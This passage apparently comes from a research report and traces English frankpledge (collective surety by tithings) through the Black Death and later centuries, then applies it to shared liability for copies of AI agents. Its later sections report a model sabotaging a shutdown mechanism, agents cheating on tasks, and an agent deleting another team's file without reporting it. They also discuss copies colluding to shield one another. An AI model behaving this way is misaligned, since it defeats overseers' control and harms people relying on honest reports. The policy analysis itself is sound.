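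Competition from the justices is a good explanation for this change, but it came far too late to explain why tithings stopped paying for fugitives. Even for the leets, the timing fits only loosely, since the justices had been holding regular sessions for well over a century before Worfield's figures fell. Gibbs also warns that the number of presentments depends partly on how many sessions the court held and how many rolls survive.

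### Tithings before and after the Black Death

The plague of 1348–49 killed between a third and a half of the English population. It could have destroyed the tithings by killing so many members and chief pledges that nobody could reorganise them. Survivors could also find land or better wages elsewhere, so a tithing that returned to ten members might not keep them for long.

Chesham is a useful place to test this, because Marshall has worked out from the head-money how many males in the earl's tithings paid:

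| Year | Males paying |
|---|---|
| 1314 | 126 |
| 1325 | 104 |
| 1330 | 92 |
| 1338 | 77 |
| 1390 | 65 |
| 1400 | 72 |
| 1405 | 90 |
| 1425 | 118 |
| 1467 | 128 |

The tithings lost 49 paying members between 1314 and 1338, about two a year, before the plague reached England. The famine of 1315–17 may explain part of this. If the decline had continued at that rate, they would have had about 55 in 1349 even without the plague, fewer than in 1390. No records of payments survive between 1338 and 1390, so the numbers may have fallen much lower after the plague and partly recovered.

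The later rise is just as hard to reconcile with a collapse of the system. The number of payers almost doubled between 1390 and 1467, although England's population remained far below its level before the plague. Marshall attributes the rise to a recovering local population, but that cannot explain all of it, because the total grew by a quarter between October 1400 and May 1405, which is very fast for a group that boys could join only at twelve. Newcomers or better record-keeping could also have raised the total. The clerk's use of the roll in October 1400 shows that somebody had begun to check.

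The closest studies of frankpledge's last centuries are of Essex. D. A. Crowley, who wrote a Sheffield thesis on frankpledge and leets in the county, published *The Later History of Frankpledge* in 1975. Phillipp Schofield published an Essex case study of the view and the tithing system in 1996. The tithing-penny totals that Poos used also come from Essex. They record money collected for each enrolled male, and in some villages they continue until the late sixteenth century, more than two hundred years after the plague.

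Tithings also survived in Surrey. Hopkins lists the chief pledges of Morden and their fellow tithing members between 1467 and 1481, and follows the careers of 41 men whose date of entry into a tithing is known. The plague did not end enrolment generally, though it may well have done so in villages that left no later rolls.

### Newcomers and the labour laws

Migration was a more lasting problem for the tithings than the deaths were. A labourer who had been sworn into a tithing in one village might be working in another by harvest. His old neighbours could no longer watch him, and his new ones had little reason to take responsibility for him.

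The government tried to stop workers from using the shortage of labour to raise their wages. The Statute of Labourers of 1351 set maximum wages and made workers swear twice a year, before lords' officials and village constables, to obey it. Under a statute of 1388, a labourer who left his district without an official letter could be put in the stocks until he found a surety to guarantee that he would return to work. The authorities still found suretyship useful, but they now required it of men who had left their employers, and each man had to find his own surety.

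Constables had to enforce the labour laws against people they knew. Poos describes them as in "an impossible situation" between the justices and their communities. Many were also employers who stood to gain from lower wages, so a constable could enforce the law against a neighbour's ploughman and overlook what he paid his own. Chief pledges had faced a similar conflict when they named suspects, but the new pressure from the labour laws fell on constables.

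Courts also used the tithings to keep track of newcomers. On the three manors Gibbs studied, they penalised men who had lived there for over a year without joining a tithing, and sometimes the men's employers or the chief pledges as well. Officers at Horstead made eight presentments about tithings in the 1510s and five in the 1550s, the last in 1557. Similar presentments continued irregularly at Downham until late in the century. Gibbs suggests that the purpose at Horstead was perhaps to control a mobile population.

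Evidence from Worfield supports that suggestion. Officers there occasionally reported men who were not in a tithing, even though the manor collected no payment from tithing members. The presence of tithings at Worfield is also surprising, because the men of Shropshire had told the authorities in the thirteenth century that their county had none. Either they had not told the whole truth or the practice had spread to Worfield later, in which case people were adopting tithings after the system is supposed to have begun to decay.

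In a broader argument about the plague, a group of North American historians known as the Toronto School concluded that a cooperative village community had given way to individualism. They studied villages belonging to Ramsey Abbey in Huntingdonshire and found that people became less willing to stand surety for one another in ordinary court cases and that trespass and violence increased. If they were right, frankpledge could have decayed because neighbours no longer trusted one another enough to make it work.

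Gibbs (2023) sets out the objections to this in the *Introduction* to a later book on five manors. Courts may have stopped asking for personal sureties because their procedure had changed. Many of the extra trespasses involved stray animals, as one would expect when farmers kept more livestock on land the plague had left empty. The school's picture of harmony before 1348 is also doubtful, because frankpledge was compulsory and a man who stood surety need not have trusted the other members of his tithing.

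### Income without sureties

Lords may have kept tithings going for the money while losing interest in whether they produced accused members in court. At Horstead the members' payments had become a fixed sum of four shillings (48 pence) a year, called the leet-cert. The lord's officials therefore gained nothing by enrolling another member, but the chief pledges did, because each extra man reduced what the others owed. Increasing the number of payers from 24 to 48 would have cut each man's share from twopence to a penny.

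This helps to explain why Horstead's chief pledges themselves had men amerced in 1404 and 1426 for refusing to pay the tithing-penny. The chief pledges were trying to share out a bill, and the refusals had nothing to do with a fugitive.

The leet-cert appears in the rolls every year from 1395 to 1444, then not again until 1468. By then the manor's bailiff was paying it to the bailiff of the hundred for the king's use, with a note that this was an ancient custom. Gibbs thinks the crown was probably reacting to the lord's carelessness. The payments continued until 1494, when a gap in the rolls begins, and do not appear after the gap.

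Horstead's officers were still presenting men outside tithings in 1557, after Horstead had stopped paying the leet-cert, which suggests that money was not the only reason for keeping the tithings. At Chesham, where the lord received more for each extra member, his officials had been slow to use the roll. A lord's interest in income could keep a tithing on paper without making it an effective surety, but that interest alone did not end enrolment.

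The older account of decline starts with changes in how lords ran their estates. After the 1370s, grain prices fell while wages stayed high, so many lords stopped farming their own land and rented it out. Serfdom was disappearing too, and a lord with no serfs had less need for a court that kept track of them. His steward might then hold fewer sessions, and any view of frankpledge held at them would become less regular.

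Gibbs accepts that lords withdrew but finds that tenants kept the offices going because they needed a court that could order someone to clear a ditch or take his animals off the common. This conclusion rests on three manors with unusually long series of rolls. A court that its tenants abandoned in 1420 could not have left rolls reaching 1600, so these manors show that leets could survive the decline of lordship, but not that most did.

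### Richer villagers and their poorer neighbours

Growing inequality could also have weakened frankpledge. The members of a tithing all stood surety for one another, at least in law. If a few prosperous farmers held the offices and the labourers merely answered to them, frankpledge became a system in which the better-off supervised the poor. A substantial farmer had little need of a labourer's surety because his land guaranteed his own good conduct.

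Gibbs finds that holding office helped a village elite keep its position, but this elite existed before the plague. The sociologist George Homans identified "an aristocracy of jurymen" in the thirteenth-century village. Margaret Spufford suggested that around 1300, when food was short, manorial officers began to report more unmarried women for sex and childbirth in order to limit the number of poor people. Chief pledges could therefore have used their position against poorer neighbours while the tithing's liability was still in force.

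Access to office did not steadily narrow either. At Downham, between 14 and 20 men usually served as chief pledges in a decade until 1508, but between 29 and 45 did so in the decades after 1550. The leet jury at Worfield also drew on more men from the 1490s, while the numbers at Horstead hardly changed. An increase in officeholders does not necessarily mean that poorer men were serving, especially when the population was growing.

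Inequality helps explain how villagers used the leet in the sixteenth century, when its officers worried about lodgers and labourers who did not belong. It is a much weaker explanation for the loss of the old liability, because rich and poor villagers had shared tithings, or avoided sharing them, long before 1294.

### Chief pledges as jurors

The title of chief pledge survived, but the job changed. The lists that Gibbs counted show how many men sat at each leet and how often the court replaced them:

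| Manor and decade | Surviving lists | Average chief pledges per list | Different men serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downham, 1320s | 5 | 12.0 | 15 |
| Downham, 1360s | 7 | 11.4 | 15 |
| Downham, 1570s | 11 | 13.4 | 45 |
| Horstead, 1390s | 4 | 12.0 | 15 |
| Horstead, 1570s | 11 | 12.3 | 18 |

Downham had about twelve chief pledges at each leet both before and after the Black Death. If each had led ten men, the village would have had about 120 males in tithings in the 1320s and almost as many in the 1360s. The population can hardly have stayed so steady. The court more likely wanted twelve chief pledges to make up a jury of twelve, however many men each was supposed to lead. The change had therefore probably begun at Downham before the plague.

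In the 1360s the average Downham chief pledge appeared in about three-quarters of that decade's surviving lists, as one would expect of a man in charge of a permanent group. By the 1570s the average had fallen to less than a third. At Horstead, however, the same men still served at most leets in the 1570s, so the title may have kept more of its old meaning there.

The steward gave the chief pledges a list of questions at one session, and they brought their answers to the next. Some may have had their own copies, since Robert Reynes, a fifteenth-century Norfolk juror, wrote out a set in his notebook. The chief pledges' discussions were secret, and in 1500 the Downham court amerced two men for eavesdropping on them.

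Much of the chief pledges' work concerned water and roads and did not require them to be anyone's surety. In the 1420s, the Horstead chief pledges had to measure the depth of the river. In 1503, the Downham chief pledges agreed that each of them would inspect a drain on St Blaise's day, 3 February, or lose 12 pence. In 1526, the Horstead chief pledges withdrew their charge that Thomas Rede, a Norwich merchant, had blocked a common path with a watercourse, after he produced charters proving that the path was on his land.

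### Chief pledges and constables

Some modern accounts say that the chief pledge turned into the parish constable. This is close to the truth in parts of southern England, where the tithing was an area and its tithingman took on a constable's duties without a new title. In Kent the borsholder did the same. The lawyer William Lambarde's handbook for constables, written in the early 1580s, also names borsholders and tithingmen in its title.

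On Gibbs's manors the offices of constable and chief pledge stayed separate, but the same people often held both. At Horstead, 27 of the 29 men identified as constables also served as chief pledges, and at Downham 22 of 26 did. The chief pledges also usually chose the constable. At Horstead, they made 24 of the 26 choices for which the roll records who chose.

A man chosen as constable could not easily refuse. In 1568 Richard Pytelyng, then a chief pledge at Horstead, would not take the constable's oath and answered the steward with "strong words". The steward amerced him 40 pence. Pytelyng served as constable two years later, and again in 1579. Two Downham men who refused in 1562 and 1571 owed the same amount. These courts could still force one man to take responsibility for bringing in a suspect, though they could no longer count on a group of ten to do it.

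### Swallowfield, 1596

By the late sixteenth century, villagers could speak of tithings without mentioning the duty to produce a fugitive. In 1596 the leading inhabitants of Swallowfield, then in a detached part of Wiltshire, agreed on twenty-six articles for running their community. They wanted to get along better and to serve the queen better when they met.

They promised to support the officers who handled the tithings' public business, and not to resent them for doing it. If a lawsuit affected one or all of the tithings, they would join together "in purse, travel and credett", sharing the cost and trouble and lending their good name. Two of them were to attend every leet and law day, as well as the justices' sessions, to help keep down sin.

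Gibbs uses the Swallowfield articles to show that the leet still mattered in a village that historians usually cite as an example of new parish government. The argument is persuasive about the court, but the word "tithing" is weaker evidence. In southern England it had long meant a place, and the name could remain in use after the people living there had stopped being sureties. The Swallowfield men did share a financial risk, but they chose to, and they would pay to defend a common interest, not because one of them had run away.

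### Leets and riot compensation today

Leets continued long after Swallowfield. Gibbs cites Brodie Waddell's finding that manor courts remained important until the middle of the nineteenth century, partly because they moved from policing disorder to looking after hedges and ditches. They kept a formal role in choosing constables until 1842, when an act of Parliament gave the appointments to the justices. A few leets still meet, mostly for ceremony, although the one at Laxton in Nottinghamshire still has legal powers over the village's open fields. Public compensation for riot damage comes from the hundred's duty to repay robbery victims under the Statute of Winchester, although it is sometimes treated as another survival of frankpledge. Under frankpledge, a tithing paid the king, and only when one of its own members had failed to appear. The Riot Act of 1714 made the hundred pay when rioters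 demolished buildings, an act of 1886 moved the cost to the police authorities, and the Riot Compensation Act 2016 keeps it with their successors. A shopkeeper whose windows rioters have smashed can claim from a public fund, whether or not the police catch anyone.

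## Guarantees of conduct among copies of one mind

The members of a tithing lived near one another and might have little else in common. Copies of a mind that runs on a computer would start with the same memories, habits and aims, and their owner could make a thousand of them in an afternoon. Should all the copies be held responsible for what any one of them does?

Companies already face a version of this problem when they run one trained AI model as many separate instances. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, can also start further instances of itself to share the work. A lineage consists of all the copies that descend from one original, including those altered later. Under a lineage guarantee, the whole lineage would be penalized if one copy offended or if nobody could hold it to account.

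A lineage could accept any of three duties: to identify the offending copy and deliver it to a court, to pay for the harm, or to exclude members that behave badly. Frankpledge relied mainly on the duty to deliver offenders to court.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest that copies of a mind might share responsibility, since the law holds people responsible for what they did years ago and two copies may be more alike than a person and his younger self. Related copies might therefore share rights and duties, for example over a common reputation.

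Writers on AI have mostly used historical parallels other than frankpledge. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses surnames and business corporations, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) uses Roman law, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) uses a band of hunters. *Institutional Bases of the Spontaneous Order* discusses frankpledge, but as an early form of suretyship and a forerunner of insurance. The parallels below between copies and tithings are this report's own and are based on the medieval evidence.

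### Registers and identifiers

Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI agent called Claude speed up the home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and brings in some small, cheap agents to test nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy of Claude that approved the connection.

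Investigators of an AI agent's actions lack two kinds of identification. Thin identification ties an action to a human or company. Thick identification picks out the AI agent itself, as a lasting unit with a consistent set of goals, so that a penalty can reach whatever made the decision. This distinction was unnecessary in a tithing roll, because each name belonged to one man with one body.

A register of agents would have to record much faster changes than a tithing roll did. According to AI Frontiers, identifiers must still work when people split an agent into versions, clone it exactly or merge it with another, and they should record its genealogy and permissions whether it exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Nearly 800 million agents lasting 20 milliseconds each could exist one after another between two half-yearly views of frankpledge.

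Somebody would therefore have to check agents whenever they did business. Arbel and colleagues propose that an agent sign each transaction with a secret digital key, and that a bank or shop check the signature against a public register. The check would take a fraction of a second. The register could also show what the agent had permission to do, so a payment above the agent's limit would fail.

An agent in trouble could still try to start again under a new name. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares this to a "phoenix company", which closes to escape its debts and reopens as a new business. *Legal Personhood*, an online series about the legal status of digital minds, considers the related case of a mind that has a bank account and whose copies all claim to be the original. Its author thinks the answer is probably to give each mind a unique identifier when it is created, and would give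 few or no legal rights to minds that courts cannot tell apart.

Agents and their owners would need a reason to register. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that AI agents refuse to trade with any agent without a link to a legal entity under human oversight. Arbel and colleagues would go further and require businesses to check credentials, perhaps with joint liability for those that did not. Broughel, in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, notes that a similar plan is awkward because nobody can impose a duty on an agent with no one responsible for it, so the duty falls on the companies that sell it computing power or move its money.

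Medieval courts put similar pressure on villages to enrol unattached men or keep them out. Enrolment seems the easiest part of frankpledge to reuse, because it does not depend on how copies feel about one another. It would probably have the same side effect, since a bank that risked a penalty would turn away harmless agents whose backers it did not know.

Checks by trading partners also cannot protect people who never chose to deal with the agent, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car. A register is useful only while somebody acts on it, but tithings kept enrolling men long after the eyres had stopped charging them for members who fled.

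### Delivering the right copy

When a medieval court told a tithing to produce a man, it was clear that the tithing had to bring him to court. The requirement is harder to define for an AI agent, because it has no single body and its operator may delete, alter or copy it before anyone asks for it. A lineage that handed over one copy would also lose very little if it kept an identical one running.

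Delivery would have to mean stopping every copy that carried the offending instructions and memories, while preserving at least one of them, with its records, for investigators. In the story of the home network, the inquiry fails partly because the small agents are gone. Rewarding a lineage for quickly deleting suspects would make this problem worse, much like letting a tithing meet its obligation by burying the accused man before the justices arrived.

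Copying could also give a court evidence that no medieval jury had. *Rules*, a chapter of Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, is about law in a society of ems, which are human minds scanned and run on computers. An archived copy from just before a crime could help show what the offender knew and intended. If no such copy existed, the court could consult a running copy that was very similar to the offender.

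Close copies may not be willing witnesses, however. Hanson expects clans of ems, each descended from one person, to form coalitions even more effectively than families do now, and thinks it may take more effort to keep them from influencing legal decisions. The people of Admington lied to protect Roger of Meon, who was only their neighbour. Copies of Roger would have had a stronger reason to lie and found it easier to agree on a story.

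Under the theory in *Legal Personhood*, a digital mind could claim a legal right only if it could understand and keep the duties attached to it, and a court could impose consequences for breaking them. A mind confined to one server might have fairly broad rights, because officials could seize the server. If it gained the ability to copy itself across a network, its rights might shrink. It could recover them by moving back to a single machine and somehow proving that it had never made a copy.

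The theory resembles the exemption of freeholders from tithings, since a freeholder who fled left his land behind. Anyone could see that land, but a mind would have to prove that it had no hidden copies, which may be impossible without close control of the hardware from the start.

Even if the group hands over the offending copy, this might not be much of a penalty. Arbel and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. When the testers told models that the computer held their only copy, which would never run again, those that had already resisted shutdown resisted somewhat more. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models' self-interest extends to their copies.

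That is weak evidence, because the warning also made the shutdown sound more serious, and a model could have reacted to that. If the inference is right, though, deleting one copy would do little to deter a model that knew many others were still running.

### Anna and Betty

Arbel and colleagues use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why a penalty has to reach the right agent. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does something wrong. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna gives Betty no reason to stop.

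In a second version of the story, each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds. Anna will confess to Betty's offences so that Betty can carry on, or transfer all her property to Betty before a court can take it. Only punishing both twins will deter them. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law should treat the twins as two agents in the first version and as one in the second.

In a Brazilian paternity case, a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins was the father, and neither would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support.

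Most families fall somewhere between the two versions. Suppose Betty minds Anna's losses half as much as her own. A $100 penalty that is sure to fall on Anna will deter Betty from any offence worth less than $50 to her. A shared penalty can therefore deter an offender who has some affection for the others, even if they do not share all her aims.

The twins show how a shared penalty affects the offender, but frankpledge worked mainly through its effect on the offender's neighbours. The king expected them to hold a thief for trial; he did not rely on the thief staying to spare them a fine of perhaps ninepence each. Likewise, punishing Anna for Betty's offence could be useful even if Betty does not care about her at all, provided that Anna can watch Betty and stop her.

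Anna could do this if she had access to Betty's records and the power to suspend her. Two copies that work for different customers in different data centres may have neither. They would be like two men in the same tithing who lived in different counties, and fining one for the other's misconduct would raise money without preventing the misconduct.

Copies that care about a common goal, and not about who achieves it, would each count the whole group's saving as their own, so they should mostly avoid the free-riding that weakened large tithings. But if the offender was pursuing that goal, the others might not want to stop it. Bostrom and Shulman point out that personal punishment cannot deter members who are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. They suggest that the law might have to threaten the group's goals, or punish whoever created such minds.

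It is also hard to tell from descent which copies share a goal. Arbel and colleagues describe two copies of Claude that differ only in their instructions, one to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to book one to Copenhagen. They might cooperate, or each might try to spend the customer's money first. Even exact copies could be rivals if each wanted to be the one to achieve something, just as a woman who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when her sister does it. Agents from different companies, on the other hand, may work closely together.

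A lineage guarantee would therefore suit exact copies that shared a goal and could inspect one another. Among distant relatives with different instructions, it would often punish one member for misconduct by another that it had no way to prevent.

### Algorithmic corporations

A copy cannot pay a penalty unless it has assets. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests reviving the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman slave could manage but his master owned. Under this proposal, an AI agent would need registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might do. Many Gloucestershire fugitives owned nothing, but the tithing system let the king collect from their neighbours instead.

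Arbel and colleagues' solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its owner would give a secret key to a managing agent, which could then issue narrower permissions to other agents. One agent might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100.

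Anything an agent did with the A-corp's credentials would legally be the A-corp's own act. The A-corp could not escape liability by blaming the agent, because the law would not recognise the agent as a separate person. The A-corp's managers would therefore have good reason to be careful about permissions, since a bad choice could cost the A-corp the money it needs to buy computing power to run its agents.

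Arbel and colleagues expect managers to share wide powers only with agents whose goals match their own, and to give the rest limited tasks. A-corps that chose badly would go bankrupt. They argue that each surviving A-corp would in time behave like one agent with consistent goals, and nobody would need to work out how many minds it contained.

Grouping agents by A-corp is an alternative to grouping them by descent, since membership depends on trust and control. An A-corp would have much more control over its members than most tithings had, because its manager could withdraw an agent's permissions at any moment, while a chief pledge could not dismiss a member at will. The A-corp would still have to pay for what the agent had already done.

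One objection is that penalties work on people because people feel fear and loss, and AI agents may feel neither. Arbel and colleagues reply that penalties can work on an agent as long as it changes its plans when a penalty would make its goals harder to reach. They built a public simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives. The reply is reasonable, but a model's choices in a short simulation are limited evidence of how it would run a business for years.

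A more serious worry is that an agent might behave well only until it was rich enough to do as it liked, and that an A-corp would give it a lawful way to get rich. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts could watch and seize an A-corp's property, that lawful profits would make crime less tempting, and that other A-corps would have reason to protect the legal order. These arguments are strongest for repeated, moderate offences and much weaker for a single catastrophic act, because a later fine would not matter to an agent that had already achieved its goal.

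Critics might also object that A-corps would gradually move wealth and power from humans to AI. Arbel and colleagues respond that governments could tax A-corps, redistribute the money and keep AI out of critical sectors. They also admit that a human owner who disliked an A-corp's aims could take all its assets as dividends, which would protect the owner but leave the agents with less to lose.

They favour limited liability, so owners would normally lose no more than they had invested, although courts could pursue owners who gave an A-corp too little capital or used it for fraud. The amount of capital matters a great deal. Suppose an A-corp has $10,000 and can make $50,000 from an offence. It has a 30 per cent chance of being caught, in which case it loses both the gain and its capital. On average the offence is worth

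0.7 × $50,000 − 0.3 × $10,000 = $32,000

The A-corp would need more than about $117,000 in capital for the offence to be unprofitable. If twelve A-corps with $10,000 each guaranteed one another, the total at risk would be $120,000, which is just enough. But the guarantee would deter the offender only if it cared about the other eleven as much as about itself. Otherwise it would still consider only its own $10,000, and the guarantee would work only if the other eleven could stop it.

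A-corps could also recreate the problem of the twins. If copies with the same impersonal goal ran two A-corps, one could transfer its money to the other, commit an offence and go bankrupt without much harm to the goal. A court would need to know that the two were related. Existing rules against fraudulent transfers would help, and so would a register of which models ran each A-corp. Shared descent might be more useful as evidence of a link between two A-corps than as a reason to make every copy pay.

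### Owners and developers

Current law on AI is closer to mainpast, under which the head of a household answered for its members, than to a tithing. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) finds that the law classes AI systems as objects wherever it has ruled on the matter. When an object causes harm, courts look for a person or company to hold responsible, as they do with a defective product or a dangerous animal.

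People harmed by an AI agent cannot always find someone who has to pay. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents under common law, so the usual rules on who is liable for an agent's conduct do not straightforwardly apply. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* adds that software companies disclaim liability in the long contracts their customers have to accept.

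Control over an AI agent is also more divided than control over a medieval servant. The developer trains the model, another business may build a product with it, and the customer gives the instructions. Each could plausibly blame one of the others.

Arbel and colleagues think holding humans liable is necessary but not enough. They imagine a Walmart employee going on a murderous rampage when the law can punish only Walmart. The company might have had no way to foresee the attack, but the employee could have prevented it by not committing it. An AI agent's owner may also be abroad, bankrupt or unable to follow thousands of decisions a day.

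The comparison is weaker than it looks because a developer has powers over a model that no employer has over a worker. It can inspect the model's records, retrain it or stop all its copies at once. Making the developer pay gives it a reason to use these powers, without anyone having to decide whether the copies can own property. *Superintelligence Strategy* similarly favours tying agents to human-backed entities in order to postpone hard-to-reverse decisions about AI rights.

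One current proposal resembles a tithing whose members are companies. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that AI firms should be collectively liable for catastrophic damage so that they monitor one another. Only a handful of firms build the most advanced models, so each would bear a large share of any penalty, as in a small tithing. They also have staff who can recognise dangerous work. But competitors guard their secrets, and a firm cannot search its rivals' computers.

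### Excluding copies and punishing innocent ones

*Law at the Speed of AI* describes how agents could exclude offenders. An agent that saw another break a rule would report the breach. Once someone had verified the report, everyone who dealt with the offender would restrict what it could do, in proportion to the breach, until it had put things right. The historical model is Cephu, an accomplished hunter whom even the lowest-ranking members of his band could sanction until he rejoined it.

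According to the same work, it is unknown whether disapproval from other agents would change an agent's later conduct. The restrictions would still have some effect because they would also count against the person or company behind the agent.

Excluding one copy makes sense if the fault belongs to that copy, perhaps because a customer gave it bad instructions or its memory contained false information. If the fault comes from the training that all the copies share, a replacement will have it too. Exclusion then works only if it covers the whole lineage, much as a manufacturer recalls every car with the same faulty brakes. Tithings never faced this choice, since one member's theft was little evidence that the other nine were thieves.

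Withdrawing or fining a whole lineage makes innocent copies suffer for a guilty one. If the copies are conscious, this looks like punishing people for their birth. Bostrom and Shulman's comparison with a person's earlier self partly answers this objection, because every copy can remember planning an offence if the planning happened before the copies separated. The comparison is much weaker after they separate, since a person can influence his future self but one copy may have no influence over another. The medieval practice suggests a better reply, because the nine neighbours owed money for a missing man but nobody hanged them in his place. A fair guarantee could similarly take a limited sum from copies that had some power to prevent the offence or had profited from the arrangement, but it would not justify deleting them.

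### When all the copies share a fault

A tithing needed honest members, because a group of only thieves would not hand over one of its own. Recent tests of AI models help show why this could be a problem for a lineage.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

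Suppose ten copies each do one task, and each has a 4.1 per cent chance of cheating. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one cheats is

1 − (1 − 0.041)¹⁰ = 0.34

If all ten always act alike, the chance is only 4.1 per cent, but whenever one cheats, they all do. The middle row in this table assumes that the copies act alike half the time and independently the other half:

| How the ten copies behave | Chance that at least one cheats | Chance that all ten cheat | Chance that an honest copy remains if one cheats |
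|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 34% | About 1 in 75 trillion | Almost 100% |
| Alike half the time | 19% | 2% | 89% |
| Always alike | 4.1% | 4.1% | None |

The average number of offences is the same in each row, about 0.4 for every ten tasks, but the rows differ in whether anybody is left to report them. A lineage whose copies always acted alike would offend on fewer occasions and might look safer for a long time. But its guarantee would be worthless whenever it did offend, because every copy would be involved.

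A payment guarantee would fail in the same way. Suppose each of the ten copies has $200 and each offence causes $1,000 of damage. Together they have $2,000, which covers one offence. If all ten offend, the damage is $10,000 and they can pay only a fifth of it. This is why insurers avoid selling all their policies on one flood plain.

Gray Swan's average does not show which row is closest to the truth. It covers 25 scenarios, and a model that cheated every time in one and never in the other 24 would average 4 per cent, almost the same figure. Ten copies of that model would all cheat if they faced that one scenario, but would behave almost as in the first row if they faced scenarios drawn at random. How far copies fail together may therefore depend on whether they are doing the same work, as copies are often made to do.

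Cheating rates also vary greatly with the model and the setting. Faisal reports rates from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three sets of instructions. The average rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent under the strictest instructions, though four of the models cheated more when told not to. At those two average rates, the chance of at least one offence among ten independent copies would be 98 per cent and 59 per cent respectively. A single published rate is therefore not enough to set a fair penalty for a lineage.

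Outsiders could also cause all the copies to fail at once. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an attacker with an exact copy of a digital mind could experiment on it until an attack worked, then use the same attack on the whole clan. In a medieval tithing, a bribe or threat that worked on one man might not have worked on the other nine.

Copies may be poor judges of one another even when they do not all cheat. If a model is lenient towards work that resembles its own, a copy might notice what another did and see nothing wrong with it. Suppose each of the nine other copies has a 20 per cent chance of reporting an offence. The chance that at least one reports it is 87 per cent if they judge independently, but only 20 per cent if they all judge alike, however many copies there are.

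The obvious remedy is to include guarantors from outside the lineage. In the Laws of Edward the Confessor, nine of the twelve people who swore the clearing oath came from other tithings. A lineage could likewise be required to find another developer's model to inspect its work, or an insurer willing to risk money on its conduct.

Models from different companies may still share faults. Of the 22 models Kouremetis tested, 21 cheated at least once under the ordinary instructions. An outside model would be a useful guarantor only if it tended to fail on different tasks from the model it vouched for. Developers could check this first by running both models through the same scenarios and counting how often both cheated in the same one.
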